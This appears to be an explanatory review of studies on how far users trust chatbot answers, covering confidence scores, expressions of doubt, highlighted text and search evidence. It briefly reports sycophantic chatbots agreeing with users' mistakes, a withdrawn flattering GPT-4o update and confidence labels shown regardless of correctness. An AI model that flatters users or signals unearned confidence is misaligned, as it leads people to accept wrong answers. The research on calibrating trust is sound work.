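As chatbots improve, a level of trust that was once too high can become too low. Suppose a user accepts 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers and can't tell right ones from wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 100 answers at three levels of accuracy.

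| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 95% | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, the user accepts 32 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones, so overreliance is the more common mistake. At 95 per cent, the user accepts only 4 wrong answers but rejects 19 right ones. Users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones make both mistakes equally often when the share of answers they accept equals the share that are right.

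The less common mistake can be the more harmful one. Rejecting correct advice about a cold does little harm if the user then asks a pharmacist, who gives the same advice. It does more harm if the user persuades a doctor to prescribe antibiotics. Trusting one wrong answer about a serious illness could do more harm than many needless checks.

Whether users trust chatbots too much or too little also depends on what they ask. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, correctly answered between 27.2 and 63.5 per cent of questions in MMMU-Pro, a difficult test that combines text and images. A user who accepted 80 per cent of the answers would be trusting any of these models too much. But the small version of GPT-4o already answered 85 per cent of ordinary trivia questions correctly in 2024, so the same level of trust would be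 slightly too low for trivia. Difficult tests overstate the error rate on everyday questions. People may also start asking harder questions as chatbots improve, in which case the error rate in everyday use would fall more slowly than test scores suggest.

Some evidence of underreliance comes from a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) formed nine teams from 23 experienced quiz players and gave each team two AI teammates, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the AI teammates' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time.

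Gor and colleagues report more underreliance than overreliance. When teams started with a wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities. When they started with a right answer, they gave it up for a wrong AI answer only 1.7 per cent of the time. But this definition of overreliance leaves out teams that had no answer to give up. In about half of all cases, teams had no initial answer or weren't confident in one, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3 per cent of the time. The AI was right in 73.4 per cent of these cases. If overreliance means accepting any wrong answer, it was much more common than underreliance, though a team with no answer lost nothing by accepting the AI's guess.

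Underreliance was much worse when one AI teammate agreed with the players' wrong answer. The players then failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. A sycophantic chatbot poses a similar danger, because agreeing with mistaken users can make it easier for them to dismiss good advice from elsewhere. The AI teammates' confidence scores were little help in choosing between them, as teams were right 52.3 per cent of the time when they relied on the scores.

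Research has found more persistent resistance to other kinds of AI. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than people, and explanations did not overcome their hesitation. General distrust of AI seems a weak explanation for underreliance on chatbots, since labelling a summary as AI-generated had little effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment.

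### Practice, feedback and expertise

Using a chatbot more could teach people how far to trust it, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

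The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question. In the first two experiments, that question was one they had felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was always a mistake.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answer after each question? | Switched, adviser always right before (%) | Switched, adviser always wrong before (%) |
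|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure | No | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and right | No | 38 | 48 |

Participants took account of the adviser's record only when they had learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not significant). In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally.

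The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the first question, when the adviser's answer differed from their own, 83 per cent of participants switched to GPT-5's answer and 50 per cent to a person's. After four questions with feedback, 90 per cent switched if GPT-5 had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Participants' trust in the chatbot started high, so they mainly learned from feedback when to trust it less.

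Knowing a chatbot's track record can improve users' calibration, but they still can't predict which of its answers will be wrong. Users can also learn much more easily about an adviser that is always wrong than about a real chatbot that makes occasional mistakes. In everyday use, they often get feedback late or not at all.

The quiz players could learn more easily, because they saw results throughout the tournament. Over the bonus rounds, their share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1 per cent of the time at first and 75.0 per cent later. This improvement in discrimination was largest on the hardest questions. The players could also silence an AI teammate in the part of the game where it could answer by itself. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, though they usually acted later than they should have.

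*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* reports two experiments in which people who had learned to depend on AI trusted its health information more and were less sensitive to errors in it. Using AI often without discovering its mistakes may have made them more trusting, or they may have been more trusting to begin with.

Knowledge of the subject sometimes helps people tell a chatbot's true answers from its false ones. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who felt unsure about the fifth question switched to false answers at least as often as to true ones (82 per cent for false answers and 76 per cent for true). On earlier questions in the third experiment, where participants felt confident and received no feedback, GPT-4.5 persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. This difference disappeared when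 the adviser gave only its answer, without a conversation. Seeing the argument may have allowed people who knew something about a question to find the weak points in a false one.

In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their own expertise in a subject above 50 per cent were only slightly better than the rest at distinguishing the chatbot's correct answers from its incorrect ones (AUC 0.600, compared with 0.579), and their calibration error was almost the same. The researchers did not test what participants actually knew, and few rated themselves highly, so the results are weak evidence about real experts. Gor and colleagues' players did have real knowledge, but the best teams weren't the best at using AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice, while teams of middling ability balanced these two errors best.

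## Tests of ways to help users judge an answer's reliability

A chatbot can help users judge an answer by admitting doubt, showing a confidence score or putting evidence next to the text. Any of these may make people more cautious, but they work only if people accept fewer wrong answers without also accepting fewer right ones. Links met this standard in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. As chatbots improve, it matters more that users don't reject right answers, because more of the answers they reject will be right.

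### Putting doubt into words

Much of this work follows the pattern of *I'm Not Sure, But*, in which Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and a fourth group had no AI. The first group saw only plain answers. For the second, half of the answers opened with doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and for the third, half opened with impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web.

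| Group | Gave the AI's answer (%) | Correct (%) | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9 | 63.9 | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8 | 72.8 | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6 | 67.9 | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | – | – |

Compared with plain answers, doubt expressed in the first person made a significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal doubt made no significant difference on any of them. This is only weak evidence that the word "I" matters, because the two groups that saw doubt differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system, not in agreement or accuracy.

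The researchers added expressions of doubt at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The doubt still seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, first-person doubt lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56 to 48 per cent, but of right answers only from 92 to 89 per cent. This is probably because it led people to check elsewhere, and a web search will often show whether an answer is right. Among people shown first-person doubt, the share of answers based at least partly on their own web searches rose from 23 to 34 per cent when the AI sounded unsure.

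Impersonal doubt had larger effects on the answers that expressed it. It cut acceptance of wrong answers from 67 to 52 per cent, but also of right ones from 95 to 83 per cent. The first-person group did better overall partly because it was more careful with answers that expressed no doubt, accepting 56 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 67 per cent in the group that saw only plain answers. Seeing "I'm not sure" a few times may have made people warier of the system in general, or this group may have been warier from the start.

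These figures also suggest that when a chatbot expresses first-person doubt at random, the wrong answers users avoid outnumber the right ones they lose only if the chatbot is right less than about 74 per cent of the time. For impersonal doubt, the limit is about 57 per cent. A more accurate chatbot would have to express doubt selectively.

Many chatbots display a standing reminder that they can make mistakes, which applies equally to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested such a reminder with 400 people, who answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, half of which was bad. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a third saw an argument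 that supported an answer without stating it.

The researchers looked at cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer and calculated a ratio:

Appropriate reliance = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, only the reminder raised the ratio significantly. Highlighting and unnamed answers made people follow bad advice less often, but people also tended to follow good advice less often. None of the three raised the ratio on the jar task, and none significantly improved final performance on either task.

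The reminder's success is therefore limited to one task, and it may not last. Bo and colleagues expect people who see the same warning under every answer to learn to ignore it. In some conditions, participants' confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

### Scores and coloured text

A visual signal can show users which part of an answer needs checking. Before testing one, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment without a signal, reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI tool running on GPT-3.5. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the group with the AI tool took about half as long.

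The fifth comparison involved a car whose cargo space the AI tool often got wrong. Accuracy was 93 per cent with the search engine and 47 per cent with the AI tool. All 27 people who received a wrong comparison from the tool chose the wrong car, and none queried the figures again. Even so, users of the AI tool and users of the search engine rated their results equally reliable.

The second experiment gave 120 people an AI tool running on GPT-3. For one group, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less, and green otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours. On the comparison with unreliable figures, accuracy was 58 per cent with both colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 26 per cent without colours. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons stayed high in all three groups, so the colours met the standard.

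The colours worked by prompting users to make a second query. Among participants who first asked the tool for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the groups shown colours made a second query when the figures were unreliable, compared with 5 of 24 on the preceding easy task. Without colours, no more than 2 of 19 did so on either task.

However, the test conditions made the colours more likely to help. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. Red therefore appeared mostly where the figures were wrong, and users could get the right ones by asking again. Even so, more than 40 per cent of people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

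Results were worse when the confidence information came from a model without such help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions like those in the 2024 experiment, with answers from a small version of GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw words shaded red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities.

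| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 65.7 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 |
| A score for each step | 82.0 | 51.9 | 64.6 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

No display met the standard or significantly changed overall accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram led people to check less often, and they opened a link for about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent when there was no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without leaving the page, but their assessments were no more accurate.

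A word's probability can also be a poor guide to whether a sentence is true. When a model writes "Antibiotics shorten a cold", "shorten" may have a low probability only because "reduce" was also likely. The highlighting would then turn a harmless word red, even though the model gave the false claim as a whole a high probability. In the car experiment, by contrast, the uncertain item was the number the decision depended on. Li and Aral's highlighting of AI summaries avoided this problem by comparing statements with other web pages.

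### A confident label on a wrong answer

The largest comparison of such displays is the October 2026 study by Warren and colleagues. Each of its 5,151 participants saw one chatbot answer about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers had no indicator, while others had a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. All of these designs except the source icons alone showed either high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

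On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 on average and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and it raised them by roughly the same amount for wrong answers as for right ones. The study did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

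The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about half a point if it was and fell by 1.4 points if it wasn't, and it fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should err towards showing too little confidence. However, the extra loss of trust was small, and may have occurred partly because people who had seen high confidence generally thought better of the chatbot at first. It also depends on users finding out about the mistake.

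### What a confidence display depends on

Every confidence display depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful. Users accept 90 per cent of unmarked answers and 50 per cent of marked ones. The table compares the outcome when the chatbot places the marks at random with the outcome when 12 of the 20 marks fall on wrong answers.

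| Marks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| Placed at random | 66 | 16 |
| 12 of 20 on wrong answers | 69 | 13 |

Random marks reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same proportion, about 9 per cent. The better marks prevent five mistakes but still lead users to reject three right answers. Random expressions of doubt did better than this in the 2024 experiment because they led people to check other sources. Users who don't check other sources can't learn anything from a display beyond what the model's confidence already contains. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, wording that followed the model's confidence helped users because that confidence was informative.

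In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their own decisions was 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI showed high rather than low certainty. This was nearly twice the difference in their confidence between right and wrong advice. An overconfident model could therefore make its users overconfident. Changing the type of explanation is unlikely to prevent this, since it made no difference to people's confidence in that study, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that it substantially affected how well confidence matched accuracy.

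Users may also misunderstand an accurate score. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about displays such as "85% confident". Some took the figure to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise number too much even if the scores are well calibrated overall.

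In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether better calibration changes what people do, using programs that predicted rain or loan repayment rather than chatbots. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 people decided whether to lend. Recalibrating the programs cut their calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions or how much they said they trusted them.

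The researchers then adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. One version of the theory gives the perceived probability w of a stated probability p as

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value in the study, people perceive a stated 90 per cent as about 79 per cent. The adjustment corrects for this by showing a higher figure, so that people perceive the intended one. Adding it to the calibrated scores made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone did.

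Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, which depends mainly on whether people cancel more readily on days with higher forecasts. Their calibration method changes the numbers but never reverses the order of two days, so it could hardly have changed the correlation much. The benefit of calibration should appear in whether people cancel at the right level of risk, which a correlation doesn't measure, so the result isn't strong evidence that calibration is useless. The adjustment will also make anyone who reads "90 per cent" literally too confident.

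### Evidence beside the answer

Evidence can help users even when the model's confidence is unreliable, as long as they can read it and draw their own conclusions. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 per cent of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had another AI's explanation of whether the answer was correct.

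The study reports overall acceptance and accuracy. The first two columns below follow from those figures if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

| Evidence | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91 | 26 | 46 |
| Three passages | 84 | 19 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98 | 60 | 25 |

People who saw explanations decided fastest and overrelied on the answers by far the most. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (it was 81 per cent with explanations and 86 per cent with the full article), because people with explanations also accepted more of the right answers, which made up for most of the errors they missed. They were also just as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

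If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would make more correct judgements with explanations than with full articles once the AI was right more than about 82 per cent of the time. But someone using explanations to check a medical dataset for errors would still miss 60 per cent of them.

The passages saved time without the same harm, though they did not quite meet the standard when compared with the full article. People accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, possibly because they rejected answers that three paragraphs were too short to confirm. To explain the contrast, Irons and colleagues draw on research on automation, in which software that gathers information usually helps people, while software that recommends a decision makes them less attentive.

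The explanations were also biased. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway. An AI instructed to look for mistakes, or to give the arguments for and against the answer, might help people more.

Search results come closer to meeting the standard. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate the accuracy of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Some saw only the answers, some saw three Google results beside each answer, and some had to run a search themselves.

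| Evidence | Right answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Showing people search results beside the answer lowered their belief in both kinds of error and left their belief in right answers unchanged. Having people search for themselves also lowered their belief in both kinds of error, and it raised their belief in right answers. Both groups had good evidence, since about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer. An error would be harder to spot on a subject where most web pages repeat it.

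These accuracy ratings don't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer. Answers with minor errors scored above the midpoint of the scale even with search results. The experiment required one group to search, but people outside a laboratory rarely open a source, so showing search results beside the answer is probably more practical.

### Changing the chatbot itself

These remedies help users judge an answer without changing it. A developer can instead change how the chatbot writes, for example with rules against flattering users or a requirement to cite a source for each claim. The chatbot may not follow such rules, and even if it does, users may not make fewer mistakes. OpenAI showed that it considered flattery a fault when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, but the withdrawal does not show whether users accepted fewer wrong answers afterwards.

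A rule that only makes a chatbot's tone more neutral would probably not meet the standard, because warmth in *The Decision to Verify* seemed to raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. A rule that stops the chatbot from agreeing with false beliefs would do more, since it would remove errors that users might otherwise have to catch. A rule on citing sources should help if the cited pages support the claims, as the links in the Theta experiment mostly did.

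Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid remedies that work. In the 2024 experiment, first-person doubt improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the system. In Nahar and colleagues' study, people who saw search results spotted errors better but rated the chatbot lower overall (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.55 without results). The coloured measurements in the car experiment did not significantly lower ratings, so such a drop isn't inevitable. But a developer that chose between designs by user satisfaction alone, or trained a chatbot on users' preferences, could easily discard the version that helped people most. To avoid this, it could give each version to a randomly chosen group of users, include some questions with known answers, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.
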